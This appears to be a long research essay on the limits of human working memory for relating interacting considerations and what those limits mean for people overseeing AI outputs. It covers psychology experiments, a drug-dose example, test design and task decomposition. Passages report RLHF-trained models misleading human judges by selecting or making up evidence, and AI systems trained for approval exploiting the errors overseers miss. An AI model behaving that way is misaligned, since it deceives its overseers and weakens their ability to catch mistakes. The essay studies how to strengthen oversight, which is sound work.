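In another experiment, Du and Sun had 220 students put letters in order. For example, given that B is less than G, G is greater than K, and B is less than K, the student works out the descending order G, K, B. Du and Sun count a problem with three letters as ternary and one with four as quaternary. Although the students could not make notes, they averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four.

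The difference is statistically significant but tiny, much smaller than the drop on the cake problems. This is probably because a person can find the largest letter, then the next largest, without ever relating all four at once. But the four-letter problems took nearly two-thirds longer. Students apparently handled the extra letter by putting in more effort, which they could do because there was no time limit. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the fourth letter made almost no difference.

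A Latin square puzzle is a grid of four rows and four columns, filled with four shapes so that each appears once in every row and once in every column. The solver has to name the shape that belongs in a marked cell. In the easiest problems, the rest of the row or column gives the answer. At the next level, the solver combines a row with a column. If the row already has a triangle and a square and the column has a circle, the cell must hold a cross. The hardest problems involve several rows and columns together. For example, the third row must contain a circle, so if three of the columns already have circles in other rows, the circle must go in the fourth column.

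Du and Sun's 215 students got 96% of the easiest problems right, 90% of the middle ones and 60% of the hardest. Guessing would give 25%. The students had at most 12 seconds to look at each grid and spent nearly 10 seconds on average at the hardest level, so some of them probably ran out of time. The fall from 90% to 60% therefore measures the effect of relational complexity under time pressure. Many raters also work under time pressure, but the students who worked on the cakes did not.

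The same experiment supports the idea that the hardest step matters more than the number of steps. Some grids required solving another cell before the marked one. The extra step added about two and a half seconds, but Du and Sun found no significant effect on accuracy.

### Chunks, slots and bindings

Halford and colleagues originally based their estimate of four on memory research. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can handle about seven chunks, which are units of any size, such as a digit or a word. Later estimates were lower. Donald Broadbent found in 1975 that people recall things in groups of about three, and suggested that Miller's seven was the combined output of two systems that each hold three or four items. In a 1984 study of visual scanning, Fisher found that people most often processed four items in parallel, with a range of three to five.

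Halford and colleagues connect chunks to variables using statements such as "John played cricket at the oval on Sunday", which has slots for a player, a game, a place and a day. They reason that the content of each slot can be described equally well as a chunk or as the value of a variable, so if people can process four chunks in parallel, they should be able to relate four variables. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the whole theory depends on a distinction between holding items and relating them, and a limit on holding items need not be a limit on relating them. The 2005 experiment is important partly because it directly tested the limit on relating.

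The best-known case for a limit of four chunks is a 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. He looked at evidence from words, images and sounds, and from single and combined tasks, and concluded that an average adult can hold about four chunks in the focus of attention.

*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) offers an explanation closer to relations. Oberauer proposes that working memory can hold only a limited number of temporary bindings, the links that record which item belongs where, and that the limit is not on the items themselves. In two experiments, each with 20 students, a list of two, four, six or eight words appeared one at a time in a row of frames. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and the student chose the word that had been there from options that could include other words from the list and words that were not on it.

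Students made more mistakes with longer lists, and nearly all the extra mistakes were words from elsewhere on the list. When Oberauer drew the words from a pool of about 1,200 nouns, students hardly ever chose one that had not been on the list. They did so somewhat more often when he reused a pool of only 16 words, but still much less often than they mixed up the words on the list. They remembered the words but lost track of where each one went. An overseer with the same problem would remember that the report mentioned a halved dose, a kidney problem and a second drug, but would not be sure whether the dose was halved because of the kidney problem or the second drug.

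According to Oberauer, people need temporary bindings to build any new mental structure, so the limit on bindings also limits how complex a new relation can be. The experiments involved no reasoning, so they don't show this limit on complexity. Oberauer supports it with studies of individual differences, in which people who are good at maintaining bindings also tend to score well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

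The limit may also really be one of speed. In a commentary printed with the 1998 paper, Cowan compares the mind to a restaurant that seats 50, either because the dining room has no space for more or because the cooks can't keep up with more tables. People may manage only four items because they can't refresh a fifth before one of the others fades. Cowan's own studies of children who repeated lists of words suggested that the effect runs the other way, with a heavier load slowing them down, but Cowan did not regard the matter as settled.

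If the problem is speed, more time should help, but the cake problems suggest that it helps only to a limited extent. Du and Sun's students could take as long as they wanted and still got more than a quarter of the four-way answers wrong.

### Four units or seven

Some psychologists still defend a number close to Miller's. Juan Pascual-Leone, the critic who wanted to count six variables in a proportion, holds that attention can activate up to seven units in adults. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) gave people the tasks each side relies on, to find out why the estimates differ.

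Many of the estimates near four come from a task with coloured squares. The squares appear briefly, here for 120 milliseconds, and the person then says whether one of them has changed colour. Capacity is k = N(h + c − 1), where N is the number of squares, h is the proportion of changes the person notices, and c is the proportion of unchanged squares correctly called unchanged. Someone who sees eight squares and is right 75% of the time in both cases has a capacity of 8 × 0.5 = 4. Someone who only guesses has a capacity of zero, because h and c then add to 1.

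The estimates near seven come from a task in which people first learn which key to press for each of nine visual features. They then see a figure with two to eight of these features and press all the matching keys. Morra and colleagues estimate capacity from the number of correct responses, using a physics formula for how certain particles spread over the available states.

Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.48 among adults and 0.60 among adolescents, which suggests that both draw on a common capacity. The task with keys gave estimates about one unit higher. Morra and colleagues suggest that the task with squares also requires a unit for the procedure, perhaps for mentally rehearsing where the squares were, and that the usual formula omits this unit.

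One unit doesn't explain the whole gap between four and seven. But published averages for the squares task alone range from about three to nearly six, so the two camps' estimates may be closer than those numbers imply. Neither task requires people to relate the items to one another. A person can press one key for "red" and another for "square" without working out anything that depends on both. So even if attention holds seven units, that is no reason to expect overseers to manage seven interacting considerations. The unit taken up by the procedure is, if anything, a reason for caution, because overseers have to keep rating instructions in mind while they weigh the case.

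### Is capacity the right explanation?

Several commentators on the 1998 paper accepted that some problems are harder than others but doubted that capacity was the reason. Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle argued that people work through things one at a time whenever they can. They said that, by the test of splitting and rejoining, arranging eight objects by size should require relating eight variables, which no adult could do, yet children can do the task. If the explanation is that children work in steps of three variables each, they asked, why couldn't the steps involve only two?

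This is a good objection to measuring complexity by the number of objects. It is a weaker objection to defining complexity by the hardest step of the easiest available strategy, and the near-perfect scores for ordering letters are about what that definition predicts. Halford and colleagues say people sometimes need more than two variables at a time because anyone who hasn't learned the steps must first plan them, as with the puzzle about the days of the week.

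Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann argued that gains in knowledge help explain why children get better at matching relations as they grow older. They showed children two sets of three objects arranged by size. The experimenter put a sticker under one object, and the child had to look under the object in the same relative position in the other set, even though an object of the same actual size sat in a different position. Three-year-olds were right 43% of the time and five-year-olds 82%, but three-year-olds who were taught to call the objects Daddy, Mommy and Baby reached 84%, so the age difference may not reflect growth in capacity. Some of the benefit remained four to eight weeks later, when the trained children scored 62% and untrained ones 28%.

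A child's capacity does not double in half an hour. Halford had suggested that the children grouped the three objects into two units and so needed only a binary relation. Gentner and Rattermann found this implausible because the grouping would have to change on every trial. Either way, having the right word for a pattern can improve performance as much as two years of growing up. A reviewer's score on an unfamiliar pattern may therefore depend as much on vocabulary as on capacity.

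Usha Goswami raised a more basic problem. When children fail a task, the theory's supporters conclude that it exceeds their capacity, but when they succeed, the supporters can say that the children must have used chunking to simplify it. Goswami wrote that the argument can't be resolved without an independent way to tell how a child solved the task. The 2005 experiment partly addresses this, because its task constrains decomposition and its displays were matched before any results came in. But if the academics had done well on five-way interactions, a supporter could still have credited them with an unusually clever strategy.

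Daniel Berch and Elizabeth Foley recommended measuring a task's load separately, by having people do a second task at the same time. Foley had used a similar method on two reasoning tasks that Halford and colleagues rate as ternary, meaning that each involves three interacting variables. The results were inconclusive, but they gave some sign that the two tasks were not equally demanding. If so, tasks with the same number of variables can still differ in difficulty, and a limit of four is an average over tasks as well as over people.

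Halford, Wilson and Phillips replied that they fully accept that such factors matter, and that much of their other work is about learning and how strategies develop. They claim that the complexity of the relations in a single decision also has an effect of its own. The matched comparisons support this narrower claim fairly well. They give less support to the idea that the number four reflects something fixed in the mind rather than how far people usually get with unfamiliar problems.

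### A number to plan with

Halford and colleagues describe the limit as soft because most studies find a range of values. People get slower and make more mistakes with each added variable, and there is no single number at which everyone stops coping. The point at which performance becomes unacceptable depends on the person and, according to Halford and colleagues, can shift with physical state, time of day and drugs. Andrews and colleagues put the average limit for young adults at four interacting variables, with a decline in later adulthood. They expected four-variable problems to be very difficult for their own participants, whose average age was 66.

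Theories of the underlying mechanism also predict a gradual decline, with no sharp break at four variables. In ACT-R, a computer model of thinking that John Anderson and colleagues describe in their commentary, a fixed amount of activation is divided among the items a person is attending to. With four items each gets a quarter, and with five each gets a fifth, so retrieving related facts from memory becomes slower and less reliable. In Halford and colleagues' neural network models, a relation among k variables requires n to the power k + 1 units, where n is the length of the code for each item. If n is 10, going from four variables to five raises the requirement from 100,000 units to a million.

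So a designer has to decide how many errors are tolerable before asking how many considerations people can handle. For raters with only brief training, it is sensible to plan for two interacting considerations and a verdict. Du and Sun's students got 92% of the two-way answers right, even with two graphs to read. Three interacting considerations and a verdict make a quaternary relation, which is usually given as the human limit. But the students got 16% of the three-way answers wrong, and a third of the experienced people in the survey would not have trusted themselves at that level. Such judgements are better left to people who have shown they can make them on cases where the right answer is known.

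An overseer can't reliably judge four interacting considerations without a way to work through them in smaller steps. Students got 28% of the four-way answers wrong on untimed problems with small graphs. Even academics who read such graphs professionally were guessing when the problems had five interacting variables.

These figures come from a few small groups of students and academics, and Du and Sun used only two problems of each type. It is also unclear whether the figures are too low or too high for overseers. The experimenters used invented patterns so that nobody could rely on learned chunks, and an experienced reviewer in a familiar field may do better. On the other hand, every factor in the cake problems had just two levels, and the graph showed and labelled all the factors, whereas an overseer reading an AI system's report usually has to discover which considerations interact before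 weighing them.

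## What overloaded judges do, and how to test for it

People who can't relate all the variables in a judgement usually have to answer anyway. Students who were lost on a four-way problem still had to pick one of the four options, and a lost rater still has to choose one response over another. The only alternative to chunking and decomposition that Halford and colleagues list is to use a simpler representation, which relates fewer variables than the task requires.

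Halford and colleagues liken this to running an experiment with three factors but analysing the results two factors at a time. The analysis finds the effects of each factor and each pair, which is most of what there is to find, but misses any effect that depends on all three together. A person who falls back this way will probably be right most of the time, but wrong when the answer depends on the full interaction. An auditor who looks only at overall accuracy may miss these errors.

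### A dose that passes every simple check

Suppose the highest safe dose of a drug is 100 mg for most adults, and low body weight, poor kidney function and taking a second drug all lower it. The table gives made-up limits for each kind of patient. The last column shows the limit an overseer would work out if they knew only the effects of each factor alone and each pair together.

| Patient | True limit | Overseer's estimate |
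|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| Low weight | 80 mg | 80 mg |
| Poor kidneys | 70 mg | 70 mg |
| Second drug | 90 mg | 90 mg |
| Low weight, poor kidneys | 50 mg | 50 mg |
| Low weight, second drug | 70 mg | 70 mg |
| Poor kidneys, second drug | 50 mg | 50 mg |
| All three | **10 mg** | **30 mg** |

The overseer starts with a limit of 100 mg and subtracts 20 for low weight, 30 for poor kidneys, 10 for the second drug, and another 10 if the patient has both poor kidneys and the second drug. This gives the right limit for seven of the eight kinds of patient. But having all three problems lowers the limit by a further 20 mg, which the overseer doesn't know or can't work out. For a patient with all three, the overseer calculates a limit of 30 mg when the true limit is 10 mg. If an AI system recommends 25 mg, the overseer approves an overdose.

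Such patients may be rare. If one patient in ten has each problem, and the problems occur independently, only one patient in a thousand has all three. An auditor who checked 100 patients at random would have a 90% chance of finding none.

The error is also systematic. Overseers who all reason from pairs would all approve the overdose, and an auditor could easily mistake their agreement for reliability. If they were guessing instead, about half would approve it, and their disagreement would warn the auditor of a problem.

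Sometimes ignoring an interaction doesn't reduce accuracy. *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* has an example in which one clue points to the right answer 90% of the time when a second clue has one value, and 50% of the time when the second clue has the other. The second clue has no predictive value by itself. Each of its values occurs in half the cases, so a judge who follows the first clue and ignores the second is right 70% of the time. A judge who uses both can't do better, because neither clue helps in the 50% cases. But this judge knows which verdicts are no better than chance and can pass those cases to someone else, while the judge who ignores the second clue is equally confident in every verdict.

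### How experts combine what they see

Psychologists have long asked whether experts weigh considerations in combination, as they generally say they do. In this research, the considerations are called "cues", and a judgement is "configural" if the meaning of one cue depends on another.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, describes a method that Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer introduced the same year. Researchers make up cases that combine the cues in different ways and ask an expert to rate each one. They use analysis of variance to divide the variation in the ratings into a part for each cue and a part for each combination of cues. Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer applied this method to radiologists who judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. The radiologists used signs in combination in many instances, but the combinations had only a slight influence overall. A weighted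 sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

The radiologists could have been using interactions and still looked as though they were mostly adding up signs, as the dose table shows. If an expert knows all eight true limits, including the 10 mg, the squared distances of the expert's answers from their average add up to 5,600. The three factors taken separately account for 5,250 of this, or 94%. Interactions between pairs account for about 5%, and the three-way interaction for less than 1%. For the overseer who approves the overdose, the three factors taken separately would account for 99%. That is only five percentage points more than for the expert, although the difference between their answers could kill a patient.

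The sum fits so well partly because it includes some of the interaction in the effects of the individual problems. Low weight by itself lowers the limit by 20 mg. Averaged over all the patients in the table, it lowers the limit by 25 mg, because the average includes the patient with all three problems. The extra 5 mg comes from the interaction, but the analysis counts it as an effect of low weight alone.

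Slovic saw the same difficulty in data from two stockbrokers, who each rated 128 made-up companies on 11 factors such as dividend yield and trend in profit margins. Separate factors accounted for 72% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 80% in the other's, while interactions accounted for only 7% and 5%. But when Slovic measured how far each effect moved the average rating, interactions made up 27% and 19% of the total. He also considered counting a factor's whole effect as configural if it interacted with another factor. That raised the shares of variance to 36% and 85%, so interactions mattered either very little or a great deal to the second broker, depending on the measure.

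The brokers' interactions also made sense. One broker treated a high dividend as a good sign when profit margins were falling and a bad sign when they were rising. He explained that a company with growing profits that pays a high dividend is probably investing too little in growth. Two of the interactions appeared in almost the same form in both brokers' ratings, which random noise would be unlikely to produce, although the ratings agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.32.

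These data are much better evidence about pairs of factors than about larger combinations. Covering every combination of 11 two-level factors would have taken 2,048 companies. Slovic used a sixteenth of that number and assumed that interactions among three or more factors were negligible, so the analysis would have counted most such interactions as error. One broker may have been overloaded, though. He had named the 11 factors as the minimum he needed to make a recommendation comfortably, but only six of them had a significant effect of their own on his ratings. Slovic suggests that using all 11 at once may have been too difficult.

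Researchers can also miss interactions by testing for the wrong kind. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed a much-studied set of judgements in which clinicians assessed mental disorder from personality test profiles. Earlier researchers had detected no departure from a weighted sum of the test scores. The reanalysis added a measure of how widely the scores in a profile were scattered, and the new models fitted the clinicians' judgements better than the sum did.

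### What five decades of judgement studies add

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249.) The papers all compare two weighted sums of the same cues. One is the sum that best predicts the judge's answers, and the other is the sum that best predicts the truth. The judge's accuracy is then

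r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. G measures how well the two sums agree, Rₑ how well one sum predicts the truth, and Rₛ how well the other predicts the judge's answers. C is the correlation between the errors of those two predictions. Using an interaction correctly raises r through C, because no sum can fully capture an interaction.

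On average, r was 0.55 and C was 0.05. With the other terms at their averages, the part of the formula that contains C adds about 0.02 to accuracy, which seems to leave little room for interactions. But the low average partly reflects the kind of task researchers chose to build, because Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero when papers on experiments gave no value for it. They thought this was reasonable given how experimenters had generated the data. C averaged 0.17 among experts and 0.03 among novices. The experts were evidently using something the sums missed, but it could have been information the researchers hadn't recorded rather than interactions.

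Judges' weights matched the right weights less well when there were more than three cues, with an average G of 0.71 against 0.88 for two or three. This is only weak evidence for a limit near four, because a person can add up cues one at a time, so more cues need not mean more to relate at once. All the field studies had more than three cues, and tasks with more cues also tended to have cues that overlapped. Accuracy did not differ significantly between three cues (0.55) and more than three (0.51). *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier pooled analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies.

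The same research suggests that falling back on a simple rule is often sensible. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that replacing judges with a weighted sum that imitates them would raise average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64. People apply their own rules inconsistently, which usually reduces accuracy more than leaving out interactions does. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even sums with random weights do better than real judges.

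These results are less reassuring for an overseer of AI outputs, because they are averages over cases that researchers chose or constructed. An AI system trained to win approval may produce more of the errors that a simple rule misses, as Bowkis and colleagues warned. A part of the table that covers one patient in a thousand could then cover a much larger share of the AI system's mistakes.

### Aircraft and computer code

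The closest thing to a test of relational complexity on professionals at work comes from air traffic control, where controllers have to judge whether two aircraft will come too close. When one aircraft climbs through the other's altitude, the two lose vertical separation for a while, which is harmless if they stay far enough apart horizontally. Whether they are in conflict depends on when they lose and regain each kind of separation, so a controller can't decide from any one of these times alone.

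In 2006 Boag, Neal, Loft and Halford showed 22 air traffic controllers still displays of aircraft and asked them to detect and resolve conflicts. They treated the moments when aircraft lose or regain separation as variables a controller may have to relate to one another. This measure of complexity accounted for a substantial part of the variation in how complex the controllers found the problems and how long they spent on them.

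This study is about interaction, and its participants were experts doing something close to their job. But other features of the displays also affected performance, so it isolates the effect of interaction less cleanly than the matched graphs of 2005. A controller can also find a problem hard and take longer over it without getting it wrong. They may well use the extra time to take the problem in steps, for example by checking whether the aircraft regain vertical separation before they lose horizontal separation, which requires comparing only two times.

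Code review is closer to what many AI overseers do. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, look for defects in one small and two larger code changes, and measured each person's working memory. People with more working memory tended to find more "delocalised" defects, which a reviewer can spot only by comparing separate parts of the code. Working memory made almost no difference for other defects. Reviewers also did significantly better on the small change.

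A defect of this kind might arise when one function starts to return distances in metres while another, two files away, still uses kilometres. Each function looks fine by itself. This resembles an interaction, because whether the first change is correct depends on the unit the second function uses. But the reviewer only has to relate two units, and the hard part may be remembering the first while searching for the second. The advantage of small changes could likewise come from having less to read. So the experiment supports the idea that working memory matters when evidence is scattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how many considerations a reviewer must relate.

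### People checking AI work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study, 36 programmers each did six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

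One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Three-quarters of attempts at this task succeeded, compared with 8% for the hardest task.

The researchers identified where each attempt failed. In six cases, participants relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, they did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work, and in five they tested for the wrong risk. In another five, they produced evidence that revealed the defect but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Only the misread evidence looks much like a failure to relate information that participants already had in front of them.

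The experiment varied whether a defect was visible, but not how many considerations a person had to relate to see it. The results therefore show that people can miss defects while feeling confident, but not that overload caused the misses. The spread from 8% to 75% might partly reflect differences in relational complexity. Someone could check by counting the variables in each defect, though six tasks are too few to settle it.

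Time spent and self-rated thoroughness distinguished catches from misses better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed another, and on a five-point scale they rated their checking almost a point more thorough, on average, for the one they caught. UK AISI asks in its agenda whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident ratings. That would help little where people are as confident when they miss a defect as when they catch one.

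*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) shows how training on human feedback can make the problem worse. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. People accepted the trained models' wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about long passages and 18 points more often on programming problems. The models were much weaker than today's, and the judges were short of time. The trained models also selected or made up supporting evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of interacting considerations either.

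No study appears to have varied relational complexity while people judged AI outputs. UK AISI's list of open questions about human judges covers confidence, time to reflect, discussion among raters and help from AI, but not the number of interacting considerations. The publications listed on the University of Queensland's *Emeritus Professor Graeme Halford* page include his work on air traffic control but nothing on AI oversight. A designer who wants to know at what level of complexity a particular group of overseers begins to fail will have to test that group.

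### Building the test

The 2005 experiment with graphs is the natural model for this test because it compared problems that differed in interaction but not in the amount of material. Each item could give an overseer a short AI recommendation and the facts of a case, and the overseer would decide whether the recommendation is right. The designer would vary the number of interacting factors from two to four while keeping the length and the number of facts the same. To keep these equal, items with two interacting factors can include extra facts that the overseer checks separately, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug or whether the prescription has expired.

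Judges should learn the rule beforehand or read it in ordinary sentences. If they can see a table with a row for every combination, they only need to find the right row. The designer should also check that the rule has no easy shortcut, such as a checklist or a tally. Designers can find some shortcuts with Ashenhurst's test and others by watching a few people attempt the items.

The most informative comparison sets two three-factor items against one four-factor item, so that each side covers sixteen combinations. The judge should give a single verdict on whether both recommendations in the pair are right. With separate verdicts, a guesser would get both right only a quarter of the time but would get the four-factor item right half the time. The pair involves six facts and the single item four, so if judges do worse on the single item, the number of facts can't be the reason.

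Within each level, the test needs errors that judges can catch only by considering the full interaction. In the dose example, 25 mg for the patient with all three problems is such an error, because it is above the true limit of 10 mg but below the 30 mg that someone reasoning from pairs would allow. The test also needs correct recommendations for the same kind of patient, such as 8 mg, or judges could score well by rejecting everything for patients with three problems. It also needs some errors that judges can catch from a single factor, such as 95 mg for someone with poor kidneys, to identify judges who approve everything or aren't paying attention.

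The designer should score these items separately. A judge who reasons from pairs will approve both the 25 mg and the 8 mg doses, and so get half the verdicts right, as a guesser would. But this judge will catch almost none of the overdoses, while a guesser will catch about half. A guesser would catch five or fewer of 20 such overdoses only about 2% of the time. A judge who catches that few but spots the easy errors is probably applying a simpler rule.

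After each verdict, the judge should state how likely it is to be right, from 50% to 100%. If overseers lose confidence when overloaded, as people did in the 2005 experiment, they can pass on the cases they doubt. If their confidence stays high on the overdoses they miss, as it did with silent defects, the procedure needs another way to identify hard cases. Recording how long each verdict takes is easy and may help.

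The order of the items matters as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but it is reason enough to shuffle the items for each judge. The study also gives a reason to withhold judges' results until the end. Its participants saw theirs halfway through, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps because they had learned to expect traps.

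Even a good test will probably overestimate how well overseers catch flaws in real work. Half of the outputs in a test may be flawed, whereas UK AISI expects that people who audit AI systems will often see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert.

### Finding items with known answers

Test items based on invented rules have certain answers but are artificial. For realistic items, a designer can use sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The designer chooses a task that the AI system does better than the judges but worse than a group of experts. The judges try to supervise the system with whatever help the procedure offers, and the experts then score the outcome. For example, people without medical training might judge an AI system's medical advice while doctors supply the correct answers. This tests how well a procedure works when the overseers know less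 than the system, without waiting for systems that nobody can check.

Experts have limits too. If a case depends on four interacting considerations, a doctor who judges it at a glance may fall back on the same simpler rule as everyone else, and the answer key will then contain the error the test is meant to detect. The experts should work through such cases in writing, or the designer should use answers that don't rest on anyone's judgement, such as whether a program gives the right output when it runs.

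Sandwiching also tends to confuse difficulty with interacting factors and lack of expertise. Non-experts may fail on a four-factor item because they don't know what one of the factors means. Comparing their scores on items that require the same knowledge but have two, three or four factors helps to separate the two causes.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al., 2025) provides five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. They contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific errors. Using them would save a test designer much of the work of writing realistic items. The notes show where an error lies, but not how many considerations someone has to relate to see it. The designer would have to count those for each item, ideally with a second person counting independently, and match the items for length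 and required knowledge.

### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose a designer expects accuracy to fall from 75% on pairs of three-factor items to 60% on single four-factor items. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size if it is real, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of judgements needed in each condition is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

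where p₁ is 0.75, p₂ is 0.60 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The bracket comes to about 1.85, and its square divided by 0.0225 gives 152. The whole test therefore needs about 304 judgements. Smaller drops are much more expensive to detect, and a fall from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 judgements per condition.

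The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, which they aren't if one person makes several. Someone who gets one item right is more likely to get the next one right. A common correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person in a condition and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and n rises from 152 to 289. If the same people judge both kinds of item, the designer can compare each person's results on the two kinds, which offsets some of this increase.

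The test also needs many different items. If all 152 judgements concern the same four-factor item, the result may reflect that item more than four-factor judgements in general. The gap between 8% and 75% in *Looks Fine to Me* shows how much defects of supposedly the same kind can differ.

Testing whether an aid such as debate helps takes far more data, because the designer has to compare two drops in accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 75% to 60% without the aid and stays at 75% with it. Detecting this difference with the same error rates takes about 280 independent judgements in each of four conditions, or 1,120 in all. So 300 judgements may be enough to show that overseers struggle with four interacting considerations, but not that an aid has solved the problem.

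## Splitting a judgement into smaller questions

An overseer who can't relate four interacting considerations at once may still reach the right verdict by taking them in smaller steps. Psychologists call this segmentation, and AI researchers usually call it decomposition. A designer lists the subquestions, assigns each one to somebody and combines the answers by some rule. In the dose example, one person could check the patient's weight, another the kidney results and a third the list of other drugs. A formula or a fourth person would then turn their answers into a verdict.

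The first three answers are easy to get. But none of them includes the 10 mg limit for a patient with all three problems, so the hard part has moved to the last step. Whether decomposition helps depends on how hard that step is and who worked out the steps.

### Who plans the split

Halford and colleagues' examples of segmentation include counting a large set of objects and adding long numbers column by column. Children work out how to count partly by themselves, guided by some understanding of what counting is for, but they generally need someone to teach them column addition.

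But a person who plans the steps must already understand how the parts of the task are related. If those relations exceed the person's capacity, they need a teacher, and Halford and colleagues think such help is available for only a small share of the tasks people face. So the overseers who most need to split a judgement are the least able to work out how. Even when a split loses nothing, keeping track of many simple relations can be a burden.

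The person judging doesn't have to plan the split. A designer with time and paper can plan one split for a whole class of cases and check it with the reduction test. An AI system can also write the questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write a checklist for each task from a reference answer. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three experienced analysts compared expert and machine-written checklists for 45 finance questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the machine-written ones. But a checklist can look thorough and still lack a question it needs about how two items combine. People who can't see the interaction themselves are unlikely to notice that the question is missing.

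### The main forms in AI oversight

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether a group can do complex thinking when each member sees only a small piece of the problem. This idea, which Ought called factored cognition, was meant to support iterated amplification, a training scheme that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to copies of an AI system, and combining the answers. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved system and harder questions. The person never has to take in the whole problem.

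In claim-by-claim checking, a more modest approach, checkers divide a long answer into separate statements and compare each one with the evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), checking a claim from scratch cost about $7.50, so an answer with twenty claims would cost about $150 to check.

The most common form today is the rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is a large example. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model then decides which criteria an answer meets. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, especially for open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. People may then write the criteria without seeing any of the resulting judgements.

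The parts can also go to people with different expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks that no single expert can do, and relies on experts who can rule out an answer without knowing the right one. Suppose each question has K possible answers and the experts are equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. If they rule out the AI system's answer a fraction q of the time, its accuracy is 1 − (K − 1)q. For example, if there are five possible answers and q is 10%, the system's accuracy is 60%. This measures how often the system is right, but not whether a particular answer is right.

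In rubric scoring, a formula usually combines the scores for the separate criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding or averaging them as the default, with weights if some criteria matter more than others. The rubric's designers may set the weights, or the weights may be derived from people's preferences between whole answers, and some methods adjust them during training. Ought used a stricter rule than adding or averaging.

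### Judges who saw one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert, in practice an Ought employee, read a review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotes that supported them. A second expert added quotes that undermined it.

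Each judge saw one step of the argument. Some saw the quotes for a subclaim and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if the subclaims were all true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
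|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. The figures are also inflated, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the judgements, to keep false acceptances rare. Three other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. No judge read a whole argument or a whole review, so the experiment can't show whether splitting worked better or worse than reading everything. At most, it shows that people who each see a fragment can together do somewhat better than chance.

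Nine false claims passed under a looser pass mark. In eight of these, the judges had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the individual steps were still too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. As in the false row in which John plays soccer at the school, every part had support but the combination was wrong.

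Judges also rejected twelve true claims under that pass mark. The evidence for some of them was hard to quote. For example, a reviewer may make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good, even though no single sentence conveys it.

### Whether smaller questions get better answers

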